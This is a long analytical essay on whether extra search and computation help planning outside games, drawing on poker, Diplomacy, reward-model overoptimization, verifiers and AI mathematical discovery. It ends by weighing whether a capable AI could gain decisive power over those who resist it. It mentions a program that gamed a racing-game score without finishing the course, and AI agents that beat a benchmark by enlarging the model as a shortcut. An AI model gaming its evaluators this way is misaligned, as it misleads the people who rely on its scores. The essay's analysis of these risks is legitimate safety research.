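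Keeping options open becomes more valuable when the rules can change. Suppose position A offers one strong plan, with an expected score of 0.9 if the next rule leaves it intact and 0.2 if it doesn't. Position B offers three different plans, each with an expected score of 0.7 if it survives, and the player can choose among them after learning the rule. If none survives, the expected score is again 0.2. A search under the current rules ranks A higher, and a deeper search under the same rules would probably do the same. But if each plan independently has a 50% chance of surviving, the expected score is 0.55 for A and about 0.64 for B. A is the better choice only if each plan's chance of surviving is above about 69%.

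Learning from past announcements and saving thinking time also become more valuable. If the first three rules all weakened long-range pieces, a sensible player would start to rely more on knights. A player with limited thinking time should save much of it for just after each announcement, when earlier analysis may be out of date and the rules are certain for the next 20 half-moves. Search remains useful in this game, but a large amount of it would help much less if done at the start than if spread over the announcements.

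Changing the rules may harm what a program learned in training more than its ability to search. In the experiments by Hamrick and colleagues, training replaced most of the need to search when making a decision, but the task stayed the same throughout. A chess engine that values a queen at nine pawns will misjudge positions badly if a new rule limits queens to one square per move. It could search the new game immediately, but it would score positions using the old piece values until it had practised under the new rule.

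Real institutions seldom change this abruptly, and real players may be able to influence the referee. But the example shows why the number of possible futures is a poor measure of how hard planning is. A single unknown rule can overturn the result of a very deep search, even though twenty known rules add little difficulty.

### Hidden cards and other people

Poker, Hanabi and Diplomacy have fixed rules, but their players face more uncertainty than chess players do. In poker, players can't see each other's cards, and the value of a bet depends on what opponents infer from it. If a player makes large bets only with strong hands, opponents will learn to fold, and the strong hands will win little.

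Chess-style search fails here, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose a program assumes its opponent will play each option a third of the time. Each of its own moves then has an expected score of zero, so it might as well play rock every time. An opponent who notices will play paper and win every round.

*Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes how the program Pluribus handles this. Where its search stops, Pluribus assumes that each player can choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. One is a basic strategy computed in advance, and the other three lean towards folding, calling or raising. The search then looks for a mixture of actions that does well however the other players adapt. Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 10,000 hands. Its predecessor Libratus, which also searched during play, had beaten four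 leading professionals at the two-player game in 2017.

Noam Brown said in a 2024 TED talk that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. This is strong evidence that hidden information alone doesn't prevent search from helping. But the comparison is between some search and none, so it doesn't show how much a program would gain from thinking for 200 seconds instead of 20.

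Poker players also know all the possibilities for the cards they can't see. In Texas hold'em, a player who has seen only their own two cards knows that an opponent holds one of 1,225 possible two-card hands. In the two-player game, a program can aim for an equilibrium strategy, which on average doesn't lose to any opponent when they play both seats equally often, so it doesn't need to predict how a particular person will play. With more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees this, although the program Pluribus still won.

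A program can't ignore its partners in this way. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. In *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (2020), Lerer, Hu and colleagues added search to a program that already played very well. The program used its partner's actions so far to work out which cards it might be holding, and simulated the rest of the game for each possible move. The best two-player average rose from 24.08 to 24.61 out of 25, which closed more than half of the gap to a perfect score.

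Those simulations were accurate because the program knew its partner's strategy. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested programs that don't share one. Programs averaged about 24 points with the partners they had trained with, but only around 3 with partners that had trained separately by the same method. Each pair had developed its own conventions about what a hint meant. A program that searches using the wrong conventions will misread its partner's hints, however many continuations it examines.

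The board game Diplomacy raises the same problem with seven players who compete, form alliances and break them. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a program trained entirely by self-play on a version without negotiation. It became superhuman in the two-player game. When it trained with all seven players, the extra computation prepared it for opponents like itself, and its style of play was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games.

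Meta's program Cicero, which also negotiates in English, had to deal with people. Its developers describe it in *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy* (2022). Cicero predicts what each player will do from the board and the conversation, and then looks for a good response. In simplified form, its planner chooses the strategy π that maximises

expected value of π − λ × (distance between π and human play)

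where a model trained on human games supplies the standard of human play. With λ at zero, the planner would simply optimise, and with a very large λ it would imitate people. Values in between let it improve on human play while still expecting the other players to behave like humans. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

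Search kept much of its value in these three games once researchers had adapted it to hidden cards and other players. In Hanabi and Diplomacy, programs also needed an accurate picture of how particular partners or opponents behave, which self-play alone didn't provide. But the rules of all three games are complete, as in chess, and programs could practise them millions of times. A Diplomacy player can lie about an attack but, unlike a real government, can't bring in an eighth country or offer a trade deal in exchange for Belgium.

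## Cheap evaluation: what more search buys when plans are hard to judge

Poker and Diplomacy are hard to play well, but nobody disputes the result of a finished game. Outside games, planners often have to choose a plan without an undisputed result to go by. A city comparing a thousand possible bus networks can't run each of them for a year, so it scores them with a traffic model, a survey or a consultant's opinion.

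Extra computation makes it easy to generate more candidate plans, but they improve the decision only if the evaluator scores good plans higher than bad ones.

### How noise lowers the returns

Suppose the true value V of a planner's candidate plans is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner can't observe V, only a score equal to V plus an error. The errors are independent of V and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The planner generates N plans and picks the one with the highest score. We can calculate the expected true value of that plan in three steps.

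1. The variances of V and the error add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²).
2. Let m(N) be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The winning score is then m(N) × √(1 + s²) on average.
3. On average, a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of any score is true value and the rest is error, a case of a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Multiplying the winning score by this fraction gives m(N)/√(1 + s²).

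| Plans compared | True value of choice, no noise | True value of choice, s = 2 | Score of choice, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 3.44 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | 5.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 7.25 |

The noise divides every gain by the same factor, which is about 2.24 when s = 2. Because m(N) grows so slowly, a planner with this much noise in its scores needs about 2,000 plans to do as well as a planner with perfect scores does with 10.

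Improving the evaluator may therefore be a better use of effort than generating more plans. Halving the noise from s = 2 to s = 1 raises the expected value of the top-rated plan out of 10 from 0.69 to 1.09. Comparing 100 plans with the noise still at s = 2 raises it only slightly more, to 1.12.

This is the simplest form of search, in which every plan is drawn independently. A planner that builds on its best plans so far may improve faster, but it relies on the evaluator at every step.

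### Rare but enormous errors

Suppose instead that the scores are accurate except for about one plan in a thousand, where an error such as a misplaced decimal point adds a random amount between a hundred and a million. If any of the plans has such an error, the planner will choose one that does, and that plan will be worth about zero on average.

With 10 plans, the chance of at least one slip is 1%, and the planner's choice is worth 1.52 on average. With 100 plans, the average rises to 2.27. With 1,000 plans, the chance of a slip is 63%, and the average falls to 1.19. With 10,000 plans, the average is almost zero.

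Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general results of both kinds. They consider a planner that accepts only plans scoring above a threshold. If the errors in the scores are independent of true value and light-tailed, like normal errors, the average value of the accepted plans grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided true value has no upper limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common, and true value has lighter tails, the accepted plans end up no better than average as the threshold rises.

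When errors in scoring plans are normally distributed, enormous ones are so rare that a very high score usually reflects both a large error and a high true value. When the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from a single enormous error, which gives no information about the plan's value.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, found an intermediate case, in which the gains level off. They also simulated searches over up to 512 candidates. With very heavy-tailed errors, the choices always got worse beyond some point. With the mildest heavy tails tested, the choices kept improving all the way to 512, even though their theory shows that the gains must eventually disappear. Steady gains in a small search therefore don't guarantee that a much larger search will help.

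Normal errors can also cause a downturn if bad candidates have more variable scores than good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose right answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.3. In a small search, the higher average helps the right answers. In a large one, the very highest scores tend to come from the more variable group. Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

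N = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

which is about 260 candidates here. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, it is only about 7. A company may face the same problem if its most speculative projects also have its least reliable forecasts.

### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

When the planner in the table compares 1,000 plans with s = 2, its choice appears to be worth 7.25 but is really worth 1.45. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. People who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

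A few options are enough to produce the effect. If three options are equally good, the one with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. If their true values are spaced one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is 0.54, and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler published these figures in a 2007 correction because a simulation error had led them to report a shortfall of 0.22 in the second case.

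*The optimizer's curse* recommends Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates. In the example above, the planner would multiply each score by 1/(1 + s²), which turns 7.25 into 1.45. If every plan has the same noise, the adjustment corrects the planner's expectations without changing its choice. If some plans are harder to judge than others, the adjustment can also change the choice. For example, a plan that scores 5 with s = 2 has an adjusted value of 1, while a plan that scores 3 with s = 0.5 has an adjusted value of 2.4.

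The plan chosen in the table turns out worse than estimated, but comparing 1,000 plans still gives a better result than comparing 10. Goodhart's law also covers cases in which extra search does harm. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, and is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies it to metrics that people have optimised so far that optimising them further is ineffective or harmful. Kwa and colleagues cite a program that learned to get a high score in a racing video game without finishing the course.

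### Searching with a learned evaluator

Language-model developers often score answers with a reward model, a neural network trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people would prefer. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score.

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as N grows. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and used them to choose among as many as 60,000 answers. As the search grew, the true score of the chosen answer first rose and then fell. A simple formula fitted the results:

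true score = αd − βd², where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The first term resembles the result for normal noise, because both d and m(N) grow roughly as the square root of ln N. The second term produces the decline. Independent normal noise can't cause a decline, so the errors must have been of some other kind, as Gao and colleagues point out.

The true score declines slowly, because increasing the number of answers from 1,000 to 60,000 raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2. If the formula held for any number of answers, a true score that peaked at 1,000 answers would return to its starting level only at about 50 billion.

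*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But Gui and colleagues found such failures were rare when they tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with up to 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers was less accurate than the average answer. One of these reward models was most accurate when choosing between two answers and 5.9 percentage points less accurate when choosing among 32. Another became steadily less accurate as answers were added, starting with the second, and lost 17.1 points.

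Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, although they doubt that real errors are independent of true value. For searches of this size, a lower slope seems more common than a collapse. Few experiments have tested the much larger searches that a very capable AI might run.

### Repeated attempts, with and without a reliable check

Some tasks have a verifier, an evaluator that accepts or rejects an answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a language model try repeatedly to fix real software bugs. It solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system limited to one attempt solved 43%. In many of their experiments, the share of problems solved at least once rose about linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, much as chess ratings rise with computation.

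Those gains are useful only if something can identify the successful attempt. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that when a small Llama model made thousands of attempts at each of a set of competition maths problems, at least one attempt was right for 98% of the problems. Choosing the most common answer gave the right one only about 43% of the time.

Iyengar also derives a formula for imperfect verifiers. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a right attempt, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the planner submits one of the accepted attempts at random, its chance of success after N attempts is

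(a/q) × (1 − (1 − q)^N), where a = τp and q = τp + f(1 − p)

Suppose 10% of attempts are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones. Half of all accepted attempts are then wrong. The success rate reaches 43% after ten attempts and can never exceed 50%, even though a hundred attempts will almost certainly include a right one. If the verifier accepted only 1% of wrong attempts, the limit would rise to 91%.

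Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in short programming tasks. They let models retry until a program passed the usual tests, then checked it with a much more thorough set. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited attempts. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be harder, and the programs that eventually pass the usual tests are more often wrong. When the researchers weighed the harm from faulty programs against the benefit of correct ones, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts were free. It was sometimes zero if a faulty program did more harm than a correct one did good.

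A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes can be harder to catch. Iyengar compared 17 models and found that the usual tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weakest model and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A verifier that is good enough for one model may therefore accept too many wrong answers from a stronger one.

### Engineering problems with an automatic score

Engineers can sometimes give a real problem an evaluator almost as good as a game's. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to improve computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies it to running encryption software on Google's AI chips, describes the steps:

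1. A person supplies instructions, a first version of the program and an evaluator.
2. Language models propose changes to the program.
3. The system compiles each new version, and the evaluator scores it.
4. The best correct versions go into a database, from which the system draws material for the next round.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which used AlphaEvolve to search for new mathematical constructions, adds that each evaluation has a fixed time budget, so total evaluation time is proportional to the number of proposals, as in chess.

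According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), AlphaEvolve's developers have used it to schedule work in data centres, simplify circuits in AI chips and train language models more efficiently. These are valuable real-world problems, so the results count against any claim that large searches help only in games. But *The Calibration Turn* notes that the method works only where an evaluator exists. Mathematical proofs meet this condition, including the AI-written proofs of 2026 that a program could check.

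Even a score that is quick to calculate can take a long time to design. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts working with AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions. In Simon's terms, they had to turn an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one before the search could solve it.

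### Slow scores and costly scores

Even a perfectly accurate evaluator can limit the returns to search if its results arrive late or each one costs a lot.

Suppose a school system wants to know how different ways of teaching reading affect pupils' earnings as adults. It can measure earnings accurately, but only after 15 or 20 years. Such delays are especially damaging to a search that works in rounds, as AlphaEvolve does. A thousand rounds take about 17 hours if each score takes a minute, and a thousand years if each score takes a year.

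With more resources, the school system could test more methods at once, but it would still have to wait for the pupils to grow up before it could measure their earnings. It could instead use an early signal, such as reading tests after the first year. But that signal would be noisy, and schools might learn to raise test results in ways that don't increase later earnings.

Other results arrive quickly but are expensive to get. If each trial of a new industrial process costs $1 million and a company has $10 million to spend, it can try only ten designs, no matter how many its computers generate. Computation can still help the company choose which ten.

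Suppose the company generates 1,000 designs, scores them with the noisy evaluator from the table (s = 2) and runs accurate trials of the ten with the highest scores. The best of those ten will have a true value of about 2.6 on average, compared with 1.54 for trying ten designs at random and 1.45 for building the top-scoring design without any trials. Generating 10,000 designs instead of 1,000 raises the 2.6 to about 2.9. In this example, more search still helps, but running ten trials helps far more than generating ten times as many designs.

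Some plans, such as a surprise attack, allow no trials at all, so the planner has to rely entirely on noisy estimates.

### Whether computation can also improve the evaluator

People who expect large returns to search can reply that these calculations hold the evaluator fixed. An evaluator is often a program too, so more computation could also help a planner judge its plans better. Games support this reply, because every game MuZero played against itself produced an accurate result, without extra work, that could be used to improve its evaluator.

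The simplest way to use more computation for evaluation is to score each plan several times and average the scores. Suppose a planner can run 1,000 evaluations with s = 2. Scoring 100 plans ten times each gives a choice worth 2.12, compared with 1.45 for scoring 1,000 plans once each, because averaging removes most of the noise.

This works only if the errors in the repeated scores are independent. If half of the error variance comes from a mistaken assumption that affects all ten scores of a plan equally, the choice is worth 1.40, and the planner would have done slightly better by scoring more plans once each.

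Iyengar measured the effect using language models as judges, where each judgement took as much computation as writing another answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, replacing one judgement with a majority vote of nine raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points when the judges chose among 4 answers and by 4.8 points when they chose among 64. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, the extra judgements made almost no difference. In a third of cases, at least six of the eight available judges accepted the same wrong answer, so asking more of them mostly repeated the mistake.

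Combining many different evaluators also had mixed results. On MATH-500, the answer with the best combined score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, it was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judgement.

Evaluators also improve with more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and let each choose among up to 8,192 answers. Like Gao and colleagues, they treated a larger model's scores as the true scores. More comparisons raised the best result that search could achieve, but slowly, roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

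Aouad and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised version of the problem, making full use of ten times as many candidates requires at least ten times as many comparisons and at most a hundred times as many. If people supply the comparisons, a planner can't get more of them just by buying more computing power.

Better selection rules can prevent some of the harm without new data. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a version of best-of-N that provably stops extra search from exploiting a reward model's errors, provided success is measured by head-to-head comparisons with other answers. Gui and colleagues used answers already marked right or wrong to limit how many candidates each reward model considers. On new data from the six troubled combinations, considering fewer candidates raised accuracy by about 9 points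 compared with always considering 32.

The reply is strongest where computation can produce new evidence about which candidates are good, for example by playing out a game, running a program or checking a proof. Elsewhere, the evidence has to come from observing the world. A city can run its traffic model a million times, but if the model overestimates how far people will walk to a bus stop, every run will contain the same mistake. To correct it, the city has to find out how far passengers actually walk.

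## Bounded action spaces: listing the options, and finding ones nobody listed

A city that knows how far passengers will walk can judge bus networks more accurately, but it still has to come up with networks to judge. If it wants to add three stops and has 200 street corners to choose from, a computer can list all of the roughly 1.3 million combinations. But the city could also change the fares, run minibuses on demand or persuade a school to open later, and nobody can list all such measures the way a chess program can list its legal moves.

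A search that considers b options at each step, without pruning, can look ln 10 / ln b steps further ahead with ten times the computation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives b as about 35 for chess and 250 for Go.

| Options at each step | Extra steps from ten times the computation | Computation needed for one extra step |
|---|---|---|
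| 35 (chess) | 0.65 | 35 times as much |
| 250 (Go) | 0.42 | 250 times as much |
| 1,000,000 | 0.17 | 1,000,000 times as much |

With a million options, each tenfold increase adds only about a quarter of the depth that it adds in chess.

### Ways to avoid examining everything

Alpha-beta pruning can at best double the search depth, which would raise it from 0.17 to 0.33, but the program would still have to consider each of its own million first moves. Silver and colleagues note that alpha-beta search produced superhuman programs for chess, draughts and Othello but was not effective in Go.

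AlphaGo uses a learned policy to propose moves. The policy is a neural network trained on 30 million positions from human games until it could predict the expert's next move 57% of the time. During a search, AlphaGo repeatedly picks the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average result of the continuations it has already tried after that move. The other is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. If two moves have led to equally good results, and the network gives one 40% and the other 1%, the search will try the likelier move about 40 times as often, but it will still try the other occasionally.

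If this leaves about five serious candidates in each position, ten times the computation adds 1.4 half-moves to the search depth instead of 0.42. In its 2015 match against the European champion Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than the chess computer Deep Blue had against Garry Kasparov.

After further training through self-play, the network won more than 80% of its games against the original version, which had learned from human games. But AlphaGo played better when the original proposed the moves. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a diverse range of promising moves, while training to win concentrates on the single best one.

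A robot arm can turn each joint to any angle, so no program can list all its options. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, adapted MuZero to draw a few actions at random from its learned policy and search only among those. A correction keeps the search from counting the policy's probabilities twice. In Go, a version that considered 50 of the 362 possible actions performed almost as well as one that considered them all. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, considering three of the 18 actions was almost as good as considering them all, but considering two was not. The program also learned to control a simulated human body with 56 controls, which would have more than 10^26 possible actions even if each control had only three settings.

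Sampling works only if the policy gives good actions a reasonable chance of being drawn. If the best action has a 2% chance on each draw, 50 draws will include it 64% of the time, but if the chance is one in a million, they will include it in only about one position in 20,000. Hubert and colleagues add random noise to the proposals so that the search occasionally considers unlikely moves.

Planners can also group many small actions into one large one. A traveller who decides to take the train to Leeds is choosing hundreds of small movements at once. With ten options at each of 100 steps, there are 10^100 possible plans. If the planner instead builds the plan from five routines, choosing each from a set of ten that are 20 steps long, there are only 100,000, and ten times the computation extends the plan by 20 steps instead of one. Large jumps helped the hierarchical robot planner with distant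 goals for the same reason. But a planner restricted to its routines will miss any plan that requires abandoning one halfway through.

Language models can propose options for problems that come with no list of them. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats a model's possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, which is a word or part of a word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 sequences of three tokens. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, much as AlphaGo's network does with moves, and it can propose any plan that people can put into words.

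A developer can use extra computation to extend a line of reasoning, to generate additional complete answers, or to compare unfinished answers and continue the promising ones. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) compares unfinished attempts at software tasks, because each complete attempt may need many slow steps. An evaluator scores the possible actions along the way and drops weak branches early.

### AlphaStar: 10^26 options and no look-ahead

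StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar, a program that plays the game by choosing from about 10^26 possible actions at each step. There are so many because an action can combine any of several hundred types of order with any group of units and many possible targets. With ten times the computation, a search that considered every action would look only about 0.04 steps further ahead, and a game takes thousands of steps.

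AlphaStar didn't look ahead. Its neural network took in what the program had seen and done so far and chose each action one part at a time: what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to act next. Choosing in parts meant it never had to compare 10^26 complete options.

The developers first trained AlphaStar to imitate players in 971,000 human games, and this alone placed it above 84% of ranked players. They then trained it for 44 days in a league that grew to almost 900 versions of itself, some of which specialised in exploiting the others' weaknesses. The final version ranked above 99.8% of players.

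AlphaStar also learned strategies from human games that it would have struggled to find alone. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it switches to aircraft, because it will use them badly. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well. The developers therefore rewarded AlphaStar for following build orders from human games, meaning the first 20 buildings and units a player made. In a simplified version of the experiment, the trained program reached an Elo rating of 149 without human data and 1,540 with it, on a scale where a program that does nothing is rated 0.

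AlphaStar is strong evidence that learned judgement can replace look-ahead during play, even with a vast number of options, but weaker evidence that search would have failed. Vinyals and colleagues attribute the difficulties of search to imperfect models of the game rather than the number of actions. They also note that different actions often have similar or identical effects, so 10^26 overstates how many choices matter.

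AlphaGo's record suggests that judgement and search can each contribute a lot. Its self-trained network, playing without search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 continuations per move. With search, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against Pachi and other programs.

AlphaStar also used an enormous amount of computation, nearly all of it to practise before the game. A government negotiating the end of a war can't practise like that, so it has to do more of its thinking about the specific case.

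### When a larger set of options helps

Real planners have far more options than chess players, so each increase in computation covers a smaller share of them, which tends to lower the returns to search. But some of the extra options may be much better than anything on a short list, which would raise the returns. Which effect is larger depends on how good the extra options are and how easily the planner can find the best of them.

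Suppose a town wants to shorten car journeys and has 100 possible settings for its traffic lights. The time each setting saves per journey is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one minute. A planner that scores all 100 accurately will find one that saves about 2.5 minutes.

Another planner considers anything the town could do, including bus lanes, staggered school hours and a new bridge. These measures also save nothing on average, but the savings have a standard deviation of two minutes. This planner has time to examine only ten, chosen at random, yet the best of them saves about 3.1 minutes.

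Suppose many of the wider measures are bad ideas, and the average one makes journeys a minute longer. The best of ten then saves only 2.1 minutes, so the planner who studied the traffic lights does better. The other planner would need to examine about 16 measures to do as well, or about 1,000 if the average measure made journeys four minutes longer.

More computation wouldn't help the traffic-light planner, because it has already examined every option. In either of the first two cases, the other planner would save another 1.9 minutes by examining 100 measures instead of ten. A better proposer would also help, because it would raise the average quality of the measures examined. But unfamiliar measures may be harder to judge. If the errors in their scores were as large as the differences between the measures, the 3.1-minute saving would fall to 2.2 minutes.

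*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of both effects in AI agents that try to invent better machine-learning methods. Each task normally lets the agent change only one component of a system. When agents could edit more of the code, they often made irrelevant changes, and their results got worse. When the researchers removed a limit on the size of the submitted model, some agents beat the best human method by making the model bigger, though average scores did not consistently improve. The researchers regard using a bigger model as a shortcut rather than a better method, but the larger set of options did include some that scored higher.

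### Searching among options and inventing new ones

Even a chess move that surprises every expert was already on the list of legal moves. But if a town has only ever managed traffic by adjusting its lights, someone who suggests staggering school hours has added a new option.

When a language model proposes the options, this becomes a difference of degree. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an idea per attempt, ten million attempts will almost certainly produce it. If the chance is 10^−30, no practical number of attempts will be enough. The planner then needs to change what the model is likely to propose, through more training, new information or lessons from its failed attempts.

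*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model that made 25,600 independent attempts at a problem with one that made the same number but trained on its results as it went. Each attempt was a whole program. To choose which earlier solution to build on, the researchers adapted AlphaGo's rule, but judged each solution by the best result it had led to instead of the average.

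One problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1955, is to divide the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that the differences between members of one group and members of the other are spread as evenly as possible. Smaller bounds are better. The best human bound was 0.380927, independent attempts reached 0.380906, and training during the search reached 0.380876. Another task was to write a fast program for a calculation used in predicting protein structures. On one type of AI chip, the best human entry took 1,371 microseconds, the best independent attempt took 5,390, and training during the search produced a program that took 1,161.

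On these problems, computation helped more when it also improved the proposer. But the contest's organisers judged that the winning program used a strategy similar to that of the best human-written programs and executed it better. The method also failed to beat the best earlier results on some other problems.

A model can learn from its attempts without being trained on them. Song, Wang and Bu (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, left the model unchanged and stored lessons from its attempts in an external memory. On all five of their mathematical tasks, this did better than training, with 83% to 85% less computation. Training only for high scores can also narrow the range of proposals. *CURIO* (2026) found that adding a reward for curiosity led to more varied programs.

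All of these tasks have an automatic score, and the evidence is weaker where a good idea is harder to recognise. In MLS-Bench, the best of five agents tested on all 140 tasks averaged 36.0 points, compared with 42.6 for the best human methods. More proposals and more rounds of experiments helped with simpler tasks, but the gains soon levelled off, and on a harder task the agent never reached the human level. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they were shown. Lyu and colleagues used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

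*IdeaScientist* (2026) describes a system that writes research proposals. On 40 test cases, a larger compute budget raised its average score from 0.290 to 0.465. But failed runs scored zero, and the share of cases with a valid proposal rose from 60% to 100%. Valid proposals averaged about 0.48 with the small budget and 0.47 with the large one, so the extra computation helped the system finish proposals but did not improve the finished ones.

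Recombining known ideas can still lead to major discoveries. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The key ingredients came from algebraic number theory, a very different part of mathematics. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, nine mathematicians who studied the proof, traced its crucial ideas back to earlier researchers. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that AIs can try all the known methods and persist longer than mathematicians on difficult paths. There are many combinations to try, since 1,000 known techniques can form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three.

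But a model with good enough judgement may not need to try many combinations. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced many new results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had produced 372 results, most of them full solutions, from about 4,000 open problems. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation on average, which rules out a search by thousands of agents on each problem. Much of the model's inventiveness must therefore have come from its training, although a longer search might have solved some of the other 3,600 problems.

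## The argument that game curves overstate the value of thinking

Planners outside games have to work with faulty models, incomplete rules, noisy scores and options that nobody has listed. Some writers conclude that a very capable AI would gain little power by thinking longer, however much the same thinking would help it at chess. They put the argument in different ways, but it has roughly five steps:

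1. Researchers measured the game curves where the simulator is perfect, the rules are fixed, evaluation is cheap and the set of moves is bounded.
2. Real-world strategy lacks these conditions.
3. Over long horizons, even the best predictor does little better than a simple rule.
4. Decisive power, meaning enough power to prevail over everyone who resists, depends on long-horizon strategy.
5. Extra thinking therefore buys little decisive power.

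### Few tasks are like chess

Steps 1 and 2 are broadly true, but they don't show how much extra thinking is worth outside games. A poker program improved enormously when it had 20 seconds to think, even though poker players can't see each other's cards. Noisy scores can halve the gains from search without removing them, and a planner with more options than a chess player may find some that are much better. Anyone who claims that extra thinking would gain little has to argue that people already perform close to the best possible level.

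Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that there are "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" in which human limitations matter so much that AI can race past people, as it did in chess.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on what limits human performance. In chess the limit is computational, because people can't examine enough positions. Some limits are intrinsic to the task, as with a fair coin, which nobody can call correctly more than half the time. Others come from missing knowledge, as when an election forecaster has no recent polls. Extra computation directly removes only the computational limit. Narayanan and Kapoor predict, for example, that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

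The blogger Scott Alexander objected that human brains evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded the most accurate possible forecasts, so people have probably not reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends on tools, including AI, as well as biology. They were comparing AI with trained teams that have such tools, and they think those teams can get almost all the accuracy that the available data allow.

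This reply makes their claim more plausible but weakens it as an argument about computation, because if people keep up with AI by using better AI, the extra computation is still improving their decisions. A few chess-like tasks could also matter a great deal. For example, breaking an enemy's codes depends heavily on mathematics and computation, and could change the course of a war.

### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

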